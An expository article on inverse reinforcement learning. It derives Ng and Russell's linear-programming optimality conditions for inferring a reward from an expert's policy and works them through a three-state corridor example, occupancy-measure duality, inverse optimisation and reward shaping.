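# Inverse reinforcement learning as a set of optimality constraints: the linear-programming formulation

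## The problem: a known environment, an optimal expert and a missing reward

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each situation. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies this function and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. In the inverse problem, an observer watches an expert, such as a driver or a helicopter pilot, assumes that the expert behaves as well as possible, and looks for a reward function that would make that behaviour optimal.

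The computer scientist Stuart Russell (1998) posed the question in this form in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*. Ng and Russell (2000) gave a first set of answers in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, where they turned the assumption of an optimal expert into a system of linear inequalities on the unknown reward. They inverted the forward problem, in which the reward is known and the behaviour is not.

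### The forward problem

The usual model of an agent acting over time is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight, and a reward function R. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action.

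A corridor with three states in a row makes a small enough MDP to work out by hand. The agent has two actions, and each has a certain outcome:

| State | "Right" leads to | "Left" leads to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 |

The three states of the corridor have rewards R₁, R₂ and R₃, whose values we leave unspecified for now, and the discount factor is 0.5. The expert always goes right.

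A rule such as "always go right", which names an action for every state, is a policy, written π. Its value function V gives the total discounted reward that an agent can expect from each starting state if it follows the policy for ever:

V(s) = expected value of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s.

The sum has a convenient recursive form, because everything after the first term is the value of the next state, discounted once:

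V(s) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′), summing over next states s′.

That gives one linear equation per state. In matrix form the solution is V = (I − γP)⁻¹R, where P holds the transition probabilities under the policy, and Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the economic and machine-learning work on this problem, point out that the solution always exists and is unique. For the corridor one can start at the right-hand end and work back. An agent that goes right in state 3 stays there, so V₃ = R₃ + 0.5V₃, and hence

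- V₃ = 2R₃
- V₂ = R₂ + 0.5V₃ = R₂ + R₃
- V₁ = R₁ + 0.5V₂ = R₁ + 0.5R₂ + 0.5R₃

To judge a policy one also needs to know what would happen if the agent departed from it. The action value Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a once in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s, a) = R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

Bellman's optimality condition, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, says that a policy is optimal exactly when, in every state, the action it prescribes has the highest Q value on offer. It may seem odd that checking single departures is enough, since an agent could depart from the policy many times over. But if no single departure helps, then the policy's values satisfy

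V(s) = max over a of [R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)],

which is Bellman's equation, and this equation has only one solution, the values of the best possible policy. (Its right-hand side brings any two candidate solutions closer together by a factor of γ or better, so two different solutions cannot both stay put.)

For example, suppose R = (0, 0, 1), so only the right-hand state gives a reward. Always going right is worth 0.5, 1 and 2 from states 1, 2 and 3. Going left once and then always right is worth 0.25, 0.25 and 1.5. Going right is better in every state, so the policy is optimal. Now suppose R = (1, 0, 0). In state 1, going right is worth 1, but staying put for one more step before going right is worth 1.5, so the expert's policy is not optimal for this reward.

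### Russell's question

An observer who sees only the expert's behaviour can run the same test in reverse and look for values of R₁, R₂ and R₃ under which "right" is best. Russell stated the problem more loosely. His task was to find the reward function that an agent is optimising, given a record of its behaviour over time and in varied circumstances, its sensory inputs if needed, and a model of the environment if one is available.

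Russell had two uses in mind, one of them scientific. Nobody can look up the reward function of a person or an animal, and Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that Russell proposed the inverse problem as a way to build computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand. His reference list includes papers on foraging bees, how birds learn to sing, and why horses change gait. Of the two papers on horses, one is about the energy horses use to move and the other about a mechanical trigger for the switch from trot to gallop, which suggests at least two things a horse might be trying to minimise. An observer who knows the right factors still has to find out how the animal weighs them.

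The other use was the practical one of learning a task from someone who can already do it. Abbeel and Ng, in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving, which people can demonstrate but would struggle to write down how they trade one goal off against another. Arora and Doshi try writing a reward for a car merging onto a crowded motorway, with +1 for actions that reduce its speed relative to the traffic and −1 for actions that increase it. This reward covers one part of a good merge but leaves out keeping a safe distance from the cars in front and behind, and each such omission means another round of tuning.

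### Why not just copy the policy?

Imitation learning, also called behavioural cloning, is a more direct way to reproduce skilled behaviour than inferring a reward. It fits a rule from states to actions on recorded examples, much as one would train any other predictor. It does not require the expert to be optimal, or even to be pursuing a goal, so its assumptions are weaker.

A copied policy can fail when the environment changes. Suppose someone rewires the corridor so that "right" moves the agent left and "left" moves it right. An agent with a copy of the expert's policy keeps choosing "right" and ends up stuck in state 1. An agent that has learned R = (0, 0, 1) solves the new MDP and chooses "left". Arora and Doshi credit Russell with the point that a reward function transfers better than a policy, since even a small change in the transition probabilities can make a learned policy useless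 while the goal stays the same.

Economists care about this for a related reason. They want to predict how people would respond to policies that no government has tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of car taxes in Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has barely varied, so a summary of past behaviour could not predict the effect of a cut. The researchers instead used that behaviour to estimate what Danish car buyers wanted, then computed how the market would settle under other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher tax on petrol left most Danes better off, raised more revenue and reduced carbon dioxide emissions.

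The argument for rewards depends on recovering the right one. Rawat and Rust show that two rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well in one environment but lead to different behaviour in another. How much this matters depends on the use. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert's under the expert's own reward, though it may never recover that reward. That may be enough for someone who wants a car that drives well on familiar roads, but a biologist who wants to know what the horse is optimising needs the reward itself.

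### Kalman and the economists

Control engineers had asked a version of this question more than thirty years before Russell. In the standard linear-quadratic problem, a vector x describes the state of a machine and changes over time at the rate Ax + Bu, where u is the control input. The engineer looks for the control rule u = Kx that minimises a cost quadratic in x and u. In 1964 Rudolf Kalman started from the rule and studied the costs for which it is optimal. *Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) describes the existence part of his problem as finding the conditions on A, B and K under which K is optimal for some cost of the given form. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* (2020) reports that Kalman found a necessary and sufficient condition, and that later work recovers the cost itself by solving a semidefinite programme,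 a kind of convex optimisation problem.

*A Complete Inverse Optimality Study for a Tank-Liquid System* (2024) says Kalman asked whether every stabilising rule for a linear system is optimal for a meaningful cost. The word "meaningful" is needed because a cost of zero makes every controller optimal, just as a reward of zero makes every policy optimal in an MDP.

Economists came to this problem through statistics. In what they call structural estimation, they fit a model of people's preferences and beliefs to data on their choices, whereas a purely descriptive model covers only the choices. Russell's reference list contains two examples. Sargent (1978), in *Estimation of Dynamic Labor Demand Schedules Under Rational Expectations*, fitted a model of firms' demand for labour to data on regular employment, overtime and the real wage. He assumed that firms forecast the future with the correct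 probabilities, which gave him a testable restriction on how the three series could move together. The other example is John Rust's *Do People Behave According to Bellman's Principle of Optimality* (1992), which Russell cites with the date 1994.

In the basic formulation of inverse reinforcement learning, from 2000, the decision-maker only ever takes reward-maximising actions, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) notes. Economists' models also include a private shock to the appeal of each action, so two people in the same recorded situation can choose differently. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, argues that economists and machine-learning researchers have spent decades on the same probabilistic model under different names. That holds for later forms of inverse reinforcement learning, in which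 the expert's choices are partly random, but not for the 2000 version.

### What the 2000 paper added

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* narrowed Russell's question to MDPs. It characterised the complete set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal, and derived three algorithms for choosing a reward from that set. The first applies to a finite set of states and a fully known policy, and returns a table with a reward for each state. The second also needs the full policy but allows a possibly infinite set of states, by building the reward as a weighted sum of chosen features. The third is for the more realistic situation in which the observer has only a finite number of recorded runs. In every case a large set of rewards explains the policy, a problem the paper calls degeneracy. The paper proposed using linear programming to find a reward that separates the expert's policy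 from other policies as sharply as possible.

A linear programme is the problem of finding numbers x₁, …, xₙ that maximise a weighted sum c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ subject to a finite list of conditions, each requiring some other weighted sum of the same numbers to stay at or below a limit. For example, suppose we want to maximise x + y, where neither is negative, x is at most 3 and x + 2y is at most 4. The conditions enclose a flat-sided region with corners at (0, 0), (3, 0), (3, 0.5) and (0, 2). The best value is 3.5, at the corner (3, 0.5). In any linear programme, if the region has corners and a best value exists, at least one corner attains it. Standard software solves such problems with many thousands of variables.

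In the inverse problem, the rewards can be the variables of a linear program because the expert's policy is given. With the policy fixed, V₁, V₂ and V₃ in the corridor are weighted sums of R₁, R₂ and R₃, and the weights are constant. In the forward problem, the weights can change with the rewards because the best policy depends on them.

### The assumptions

Behaviour on its own pins down very little. If the discount factor, the transition probabilities and the rewards are all unknown, Rawat and Rust count 1 + |S|(|A| − 1) + |S|²|A| unknowns for |S| states and |A| actions, against |S|(|A| − 1) free numbers in a policy that may mix its actions at random. For three states and two actions that makes 22 unknowns and 3 numbers to find them with. The basic formulation therefore fixes almost everything except the reward:

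- The observer knows the transition probabilities, and the expert acts on the same ones. Someone who wrongly believes a door to be locked will look like someone who dislikes the room behind it.
- The observer knows the discount factor. Give the corridor the rewards (1, 0, 3), and always going right is optimal for γ of at least 1/3; a less patient agent with exactly the same rewards would stay in state 1.
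- Both parties see the full state. If a driver brakes for ice that the recording leaves out, the braking will look arbitrary.
- The expert is optimal in every state, including states that it seldom visits. This is a severe demand, and methods for imperfect experts exist because people do not meet it. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), a policy with one wrong turn anywhere in the corridor is enough to rule that reward out.
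- The reward depends on the state alone. Arora and Doshi list two broader forms, in which it also depends on the action, or on the action and the state that follows. The narrow form leaves no room for the effort or fuel that an action costs, unless the state itself records it. In exchange, all actions open to the agent in a given state earn the same immediate reward, so the only thing that can make one better than another is where it leads.

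## Writing the expert's optimality as linear inequalities

When rewards depend only on the state, an optimal expert always chooses an action that maximizes the expected value of the next state. A theorem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* expresses this requirement as linear inequalities that a linear-programming solver can use.

Suppose there are n states and k actions, and the expert takes the same action, a₁, in every state. (An expert whose action varies from state to state needs only a change of labels, which comes later.) Let P₁ be the n × n matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the probability of moving from s to s′ under a₁, and let Pₐ be the same matrix for another action a. Write R for the column of n rewards and I for the identity matrix. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if

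(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a other than a₁,

where "≥ 0" means that no entry of the column on the left is negative.

### The proof

The expert's values are V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹R, as in the previous section. Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, expand the inverse as the sum I + γP₁ + γ²P₁² + …, so the entry in row s and column s′ is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when the expert starts in s. For the corridor, the rows are (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2). Starting from state 1, the expert is in state 1 once with weight 1, in state 2 once with weight 0.5, and then in state 3 forever, with weights 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to 0.5.

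Bellman's condition requires a₁ to have the highest action value in every state:

R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₁) V(s′) ≥ R(s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′).

R(s) appears on both sides and cancels. Dividing by γ then leaves P₁V ≥ PₐV, one inequality for each state. This means that no other action may lead to next states with a higher expected value under the expert's own value function. In each state, the difference between the two sides is the margin of a₁ over a, which equals the gap between the two action values divided by γ.

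Substituting (I − γP₁)⁻¹R for V gives the theorem. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, present the argument as a chain of equivalences, so a reward satisfies the inequalities if and only if it makes the expert optimal.

### Why the result is linear in the reward

The matrix (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ does not depend on R, so an observer can compute it once from the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Each row then gives one condition, that the sum of the rewards weighted by the row's entries is not negative.

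In the forward problem, the best attainable value is not linear in the reward, because the best policy changes with the reward. Under the reward (1, 0, 0), an agent that starts in state 1 of the corridor does best to stay there, which is worth 2. Under (0, 0, 1), it does best to go right, which is worth 0.5. If the best attainable value were linear, it would be 2.5 under the sum of the two rewards, (1, 0, 1). It is only 2, because the agent cannot both stay in state 1 and move to state 3. The value of a fixed policy, such as always going right, does add up: 1 under the first reward, 0.5 under the second and 1.5 under their sum.

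The value of each fixed policy is linear in R. The best attainable value is the maximum of these linear functions, so its graph has a kink wherever the best policy changes.

### The corridor

From state 1, "right" leads to state 2 and "left" leads back to state 1, so the margin of right over left is V₂ − V₁. The other two states work the same way. Putting in the expert's values gives one row of weights for each state:

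| State | Margin | Weights on R₁, R₂, R₃ | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | V₂ − V₁ | (−1, 0.5, 0.5) | R₁ ≤ (R₂ + R₃)/2 |
| 2 | V₃ − V₁ | (−1, −0.5, 1.5) | R₁ + 0.5R₂ ≤ 1.5R₃ |
| 3 | V₃ − V₂ | (0, −1, 1) | R₂ ≤ R₃ |

The row for state 2 is the sum of the other two rows, so its condition holds whenever theirs do. That leaves R₃ ≥ R₂ and R₁ ≤ (R₂ + R₃)/2. In terms of values, always going right is optimal exactly when V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃.

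The condition R₃ ≥ R₂ means that an agent in state 3 gains nothing by stepping back to state 2 for one turn and then returning. The other condition, that R₁ is at most half of R₂ + R₃, means that an agent in state 1 gains nothing by waiting a turn before setting off. Waiting earns R₁ once more but delays a stream of rewards worth R₂ + R₃, and the delay halves the stream's value.

The plain average comes from the discount factor of 0.5. For a general γ, the same calculation gives R₁ ≤ (1 − γ)R₂ + γR₃, while R₂ ≤ R₃ is unchanged. So the reward (1, 0, 3) fits an expert who always goes right only when γ is at least 1/3.

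Here are three candidate rewards, with their margins:

| Reward | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Is always going right optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Yes |
| (0.4, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | Yes |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | No |

An expert with the reward (0.4, 0, 1) gains something in state 1 but leaves because state 3 is worth more. It behaves exactly like an expert with the reward (0, 0, 1). The reward (0, 1, 0) violates the inequalities in two states, because an expert who wanted to be in state 2 would not walk past it and then stay in state 3 for ever.

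### Other experts, and the number of inequalities

Few experts take the same action in every state, but action names carry no information in this model, so the actions can be relabeled in each state to make the expert's choice a₁. Row s of P₁ then holds the transition probabilities of the expert's action in state s, and the theorem applies unchanged. Parr's lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024) first state the inequalities with the transition matrix of a general expert policy and then explicitly renumber the actions.

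An expert who goes right in states 1 and 2 but left in state 3 ends up alternating between states 2 and 3. After the swap in state 3, the three rows of P₁ send the agent to states 2, 3 and 2. Solving for the values gives V₂ = (4R₂ + 2R₃)/3 and V₃ = (2R₂ + 4R₃)/3, with V₁ = R₁ + 0.5V₂ as before, and the inequalities reduce to R₁ ≤ R₃ ≤ R₂. The agent cannot stay in state 2 for two consecutive steps, so an expert who likes that state best keeps leaving and returning through whichever neighbour it prefers. The reward (0, 1, 0) satisfies these inequalities, although it violated those for the expert in the main example.

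Comparing a₁ with itself only gives 0 ≥ 0, so each of the n states has k − 1 useful comparisons, for a total of n(k − 1) inequalities. The corridor has three inequalities, and a ten-by-ten grid with four possible moves has 300, which a modern solver can handle easily.

The condition can also be written by comparing the expert's whole policy with every other policy, as IISc's *Lecture 23 Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does. Those inequalities are linear in the reward too, since each policy's value is, but there is a set of them for every policy, and n states with k actions allow kⁿ policies. The grid has 4¹⁰⁰ policies, or about 10⁶⁰. The theorem needs only 300 inequalities because Bellman's condition can be verified by checking single departures from the expert's policy.

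### Rewards that depend on the action

A reward that depends only on the state cannot penalize particular actions, so let r(s, a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. The immediate rewards no longer cancel when two actions are compared, so the constraints must compare whole action values. The advantage of an action, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), is the gain from taking a once in state s instead of doing what the expert does. The expert is optimal exactly when every advantage is at most zero. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (Çelikok, van de Meent and Oliehoek, 2024) points out that if an advantage were positive, departing from the expert's policy in that state would improve the return. If none is positive, V satisfies Bellman's optimality equation and the policy is optimal.

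These conditions are still linear. The expert's values depend only on the rewards for the actions that it takes. If r₁ is the column of those rewards and rₐ the column of rewards for action a, then V = (I − γP₁)⁻¹r₁, and the condition for a becomes

r₁ − rₐ + γ(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹r₁ ≥ 0.

When rewards depend only on the state, r₁ and rₐ are equal and cancel, leaving the original theorem's inequalities multiplied by γ. Letting rewards also depend on the action keeps the number of inequalities at n(k − 1) but raises the number of unknown rewards from n to nk.

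Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, go a step further and give a formula that produces every consistent reward directly:

r(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a).

E[V(s′)] is the expected value of the next state after action a in state s. V can assign any number to each state. ζ (zeta) assigns a nonnegative number to each state-action pair, and this number must be zero for the expert's actions.

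Let V be the expert's value function under any consistent reward r, and let ζ(s, a) = V(s) − Q(s, a). ζ is minus the advantage, so it is never negative when the expert is optimal, and it is zero on the expert's actions because Q and V are equal there. By definition, Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]. Replacing Q(s, a) with V(s) − ζ(s, a) and solving for r gives the formula.

For the converse, choose any V and any permitted ζ, and define r by the formula. The ζ term is zero for the expert's actions, so V(s) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] for those actions. The expert's value function under r is the only solution to this equation, so it equals V. Every advantage is then −ζ(s, a), which is at most zero, so the expert is optimal.

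This formula lets us write down consistent rewards without solving anything. For the corridor, if we set V to zero everywhere and let ζ be 1 for "left" in each state, the reward is 0 for going right and −1 for going left. This describes an expert who dislikes going left but has no interest in the right-hand end. If we instead set V to (0.5, 1, 2) and let ζ for "left" be 0.25, 0.75 and 0.5 in the three states, the formula gives 0 for both actions in states 1 and 2 and 1 for both actions in state 3, which is the reward (0, 0, 1) again.

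The expert's choices determine neither ζ nor V. ζ measures how much the expert would lose by taking another action once. Metelli and colleagues remark that an observer who sees the expert choose an action can conclude that it is optimal but cannot tell how much worse the alternatives are. V is free because the term V(s) − γE[V(s′)] changes the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it cannot affect the choice between them. This is potential shaping with the sign reversed. Metelli and colleagues use the formula mainly to work out how errors in the estimated transition probabilities and policy lead to errors in the reward.

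V has n free entries and ζ has n(k − 1), which together match the nk unknown rewards, so each consistent reward corresponds to exactly one choice of V and ζ. A reward that depends only on the state leaves much less freedom. For r(s, a) to be the same for every action, ζ(s, a) must equal γ times the margin, so V determines ζ. V is also constrained, because the margins must not be negative. In the corridor, this condition is again V₁ ≤ V₂ ≤ V₃.

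### Experts who randomise

Some experts choose between actions at random. Write π(a | s) for the probability that the expert takes action a in state s. The value of a state is then an average of action values:

V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summing over actions a.

V(s) is the average of the action values under the expert's policy, so if no action value exceeds V(s), every action the expert sometimes takes must have a value of exactly V(s). Metelli and colleagues therefore require the advantage to be zero for actions the expert takes and at most zero for the others. For an expert who never randomises, the first requirement holds by definition and adds no constraint.

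When the expert randomises and rewards depend only on the state, the average transition matrix P_π replaces P₁, and some of the inequalities become equations. If the expert tosses a coin in state 1 of the corridor and goes right in the other two states, both actions in state 1 must be optimal. This requires V₁ = V₂, which gives R₁ = (R₂ + R₃)/2. The reward (0.5, 0, 1) satisfies this equation, but (0, 0, 1) and (0.4, 0, 1) do not. If the expert randomised in all three states, optimality would require V₁ = V₂ = V₃, which holds only if the three rewards are equal.

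So a randomising expert reveals more than a deterministic one, provided it really is optimal. An expert who goes right 99 times in 100 yields the same equation as one who tosses a fair coin. I would not want to apply this to people, because they make mistakes. If an expert who prefers to go right slips once in a hundred times, and the observer records the slips as part of the policy, applying the theorem means treating the expert as indifferent, which rules out the true reward.

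Metelli and colleagues add that if the advantage of every unplayed action is strictly negative, the expert's policy is the only optimal one. This is right for deterministic experts, but when an expert mixes two tied actions, any other mixture of the two is also optimal.

### Occupancy measures and duality

One can reach similar conditions by asking how often the expert does each thing, without computing its value function at all. Let μ₀(s) be the probability that the agent starts in state s. The occupancy measure d of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

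d(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ × (probability of being in s and taking a at time t), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. An expert who starts in state 1 of the corridor and always goes right has occupancy 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on the pairs (1, right), (2, right) and (3, right), and zero on the rest. The policy's expected discounted reward, multiplied by 1 − γ, is Σ r(s, a)d(s, a), or rᵀd for short.

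This turns the forward problem into a linear programme that finds the occupancy measure d maximising rᵀd. A non-negative vector d is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when the total weight on each state equals the weight that starts there plus the discounted weight that arrives through transitions. In matrix form, this condition is Md = (1 − γ)μ₀. The entry of M in the row for state s′ and the column for pair (s, a) is 1[s′ = s] − γP(s′ | s, a), where 1[s′ = s] is 1 if s′ = s and 0 otherwise.

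The forward problem is a linear programme even though the best value is not linear in the reward, because rᵀd is linear in either r or d only while the other stays fixed. In the forward problem r is fixed and we search over d, whereas in the inverse problem the expert supplies d and we search over r.

Every linear programme that maximises something has a partner that minimises something else, called its dual, and when the first has a best value the second has the same one. The dual here assigns a number v(s) to each state. It minimises (1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv subject to Mᵀv ≥ r, which written out is

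v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] for every state s and action a.

Any v that satisfies this is an upper bound on what an agent can achieve from each state. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use the pair of programmes to state the expert's optimality as follows: an expert with occupancy measure d is optimal for r if and only if some v satisfies

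(1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv = rᵀd and Mᵀv ≥ r.

The "if" part holds because the occupancy measure d′ of any other policy satisfies rᵀd′ ≤ (Mᵀv)ᵀd′ = vᵀMd′ = (1 − γ)μ₀ᵀv = rᵀd, so the other policy does no better. For the "only if" part, v can be taken to be the best attainable value from each state. The conditions are linear in r and v together and require no matrix inversion, but they add n unknowns.

Junca and Leiva (2025), in *Apprenticeship learning with prior beliefs using inverse optimization*, write the equation in a form that shows its link to the formula of Metelli and colleagues. (They use costs where this account uses rewards, which only flips signs.) Since Md = (1 − γ)μ₀, the equation amounts to (Mᵀv − r)ᵀd = 0. Neither Mᵀv − r nor d has negative entries, so the sum can be zero only if Mᵀv − r is zero wherever d is positive, a condition called complementary slackness. Setting ζ = Mᵀv − r gives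 r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − ζ(s, a), which is Metelli and colleagues' formula, except that ζ has to be zero only on the state-action pairs that the expert reaches.

That exception matters when the expert does not visit every state. The theorem from 2000 requires the expert's action to be the best one in every state, whereas the duality version requires only that no other policy does better from the start distribution. Suppose the expert starts in state 3 of the corridor and stays there. For rewards on states, the duality version then reduces to R₂ ≤ R₃ and R₁ + R₂ ≤ 2R₃, which mean that the expert gains nothing by visiting state 2 or by moving to state 1 for good. The reward (2, 0, 3) satisfies both inequalities but fails the original test, because an agent in state 1 would earn a total of 4 by staying there and only 3.5 by going right. This does not reduce the expert's total reward, because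 the expert never enters state 1.

*How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (2024) also defines the consistent set so that the reward can favour the "wrong" action in states that the expert has no chance of visiting. Junca and Leiva assume that every state has a positive probability of being the starting state, so every state has positive weight in d and the two versions agree.

Which version to use depends on what the reward is for. Recordings contain only the states the expert visited and cannot support claims about what it would have done elsewhere, so the duality version imposes only constraints that the recordings can support. But if a robot is trained on a reward like (2, 0, 3) and then started in state 1, it will do something the expert might never have done.

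Both versions assume that the expert maximises rᵀd. Çelikok and colleagues describe a captain who prefers port A to port B, with rewards of 10 and 5, and loses 100 by straying into dangerous water. The captain is tired and knows it, so heads for port B because that route leaves more room for error. Under the true reward, sailing straight to port A is the only optimal policy. The captain's policy therefore violates the inequalities for that reward, and the consistent set excludes it no matter how many recordings of the same captain are available.

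### Inverse optimisation

Operations researchers call the general version of this problem inverse optimisation. In *Inverse Optimization*, Ahuja and Orlin (2001) start with an optimisation problem, a feasible solution x⁰ and a list of costs c, and look for the smallest change to c that makes x⁰ optimal. In one of their examples, geologists do not know accurately how long seismic waves take to cross each patch of ground. They assume that the waves follow the quickest path and adjust their estimates of these times to fit the observed arrival times.

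Suppose we observe someone choosing the corner (3, 0.5) of the small linear programme from the previous section, and we want to know which objectives c₁x + c₂y would explain that choice. The limits x ≤ 3 and x + 2y ≤ 4 both bind there. By duality and complementary slackness, the corner is optimal exactly when (c₁, c₂) is a sum of non-negative multiples of (1, 0) and (1, 2), the coefficients of the two binding limits. That means c₂ ≥ 0 and c₁ ≥ c₂/2. If we had believed the weights were (1, 4), they would violate the second inequality, and the smallest correction, measured by the sum of absolute changes, would be to raise c₁ to 2.

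Ahuja and Orlin call a cost vector "inverse feasible" if it makes x⁰ optimal. They prove that when the original problem is a linear programme, finding the inverse feasible vector nearest to a given cost vector is also a linear programme, whether distance is the sum of absolute changes or the largest single change. In inverse reinforcement learning, the original problem is the occupancy programme, x⁰ is the expert's d, and the unknown objective is the reward, so the inverse feasible vectors are the consistent rewards.

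For a long time, few people used the connection. The survey *Inverse Optimization* (2021) reports that Erkin and colleagues used the linear programme and complementary slackness to estimate an MDP's reward in 2010, and that the inverse optimisation and inverse reinforcement learning literatures developed in parallel with little exchange. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats inverse reinforcement learning as part of inverse optimisation.

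The two fields still usually differ in whether the problem includes a prior estimate. Ahuja and Orlin start with an estimate c, and staying close to it singles out an answer or at least narrows the choice. In the 2000 formulation, the observer has no prior estimate of the reward. Junca and Leiva reintroduce one by looking for a cost function close to the observer's prior estimate.

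## Which rewards satisfy the inequalities

The inequalities always have a solution, because a reward of zero in every state satisfies them. Every policy is then worth zero, so no departure from the expert's policy gains anything. A reward of 5 in every state also satisfies them, because the agent collects 5 at each step whatever it does, for a discounted total of 5/(1 − γ). These constant rewards fit any expert, so an observer who finds one learns nothing about the expert being observed.

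Every constant reward satisfies the inequalities, with all margins equal to zero. A constant reward makes V the same in every state. Each row of a transition matrix contains the probabilities of all possible next states and so sums to 1, which makes P₁V and PₐV equal. Each row of (P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ must therefore sum to zero, as the corridor's three rows (−1, 0.5, 0.5), (−1, −0.5, 1.5) and (0, −1, 1) do.

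Constants in the reward can change which policy is optimal unless the process never stops. Suppose that reaching state 3 ends the run, which we can model by keeping the agent there forever with a reward fixed at zero. A reward of 1 in states 1 and 2 then keeps the agent out of state 3, because staying in state 1 is worth 2 and leaving by the shortest route is worth only 1.5. If the reward in those two states is −1 instead, the agent takes the shortest route to state 3.

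### Why strict optimality is not enough

One possible fix is to require every margin to be positive, so that the expert's policy is the only optimal one. This excludes zero and all other constant rewards, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero still pass. For example, (0, 0, 1) makes always going right strictly optimal, and so does (0, 0, 0.001), whose margins are 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.001. Skanda Vaidyanath's review of the 2000 paper reports that Ng and Russell rejected this fix because it allows rewards so close to zero.

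A linear programme also cannot require margins to be strictly positive, because its conditions have to be of the "at least" or "at most" kind. An observer could instead require each margin to be at least 1. That removes the tiny rewards, but any reward with positive margins meets the requirement when multiplied by a large enough number, so the requirement only fixes the unit of measurement. It does not help to choose between (0, 0, 1) and (0.4, 0, 1). For some experts, no reward gives positive margins, so no reward meets the requirement.

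### A cone of rewards

Any positive multiple of a consistent reward is also consistent, and so is the sum of two consistent rewards, because the margins are linear in the reward. If neither reward has a negative margin, their sum has none either. The consistent rewards therefore form a convex cone. Multiplying by a negative number can make a consistent reward inconsistent. For example, (0, 0, −1) would make an expert in state 3 prefer to leave.

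For the corridor we can write down the whole cone. Every consistent reward has the form

R = c(1, 1, 1) + a(−1, 0, 0) + b(0.5, 0, 1),

where c is any number and a and b are not negative. Here c is R₂, a is the margin in state 1 and b is the margin in state 3. The reward (−1, 0, 0) belongs to an expert who wants to get away from state 1 and does not care what comes after. The reward (0.5, 0, 1) belongs to one who likes the right-hand end best but is indifferent about when to leave state 1. Always going right fits either motive and any blend of the two. For (0, 0, 1), the blend is a = 0.5 and b = 1.

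The inequalities R₂ ≤ R₃ and R₁ ≤ (R₂ + R₃)/2 each cut the three-dimensional space of rewards in half, along planes that are at right angles to each other. The cone is therefore exactly a quarter of the space. If the three rewards are independent draws from the same normal distribution centred on zero, always going right is optimal with probability 1/4.

### Changes that are harmless everywhere

Some of this freedom does no damage in any environment. Doubling all the rewards doubles the value of every policy and leaves the ranking alone. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, identified a much larger harmless change, known as potential shaping. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, its potential, and add

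γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward whenever the agent moves from s to s′.

To see why this changes nothing, add up the extra rewards along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with the usual discounting:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels against the second bracket, γ²Φ(s₂) cancels against the third, and so on. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, because later potentials are multiplied by smaller and smaller powers of γ. Every path from s₀ therefore changes in value by the same amount. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) state the result in terms of action values. Q(s, a) and V(s) both fall by Φ(s), so the advantages stay the same.

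Adding a constant to the reward is a special case of shaping. If Φ is k in every state, the shaping term is (γ − 1)k at every step. Terminal states must have zero potential, which is why adding a constant was not harmless in the corridor with an exit.

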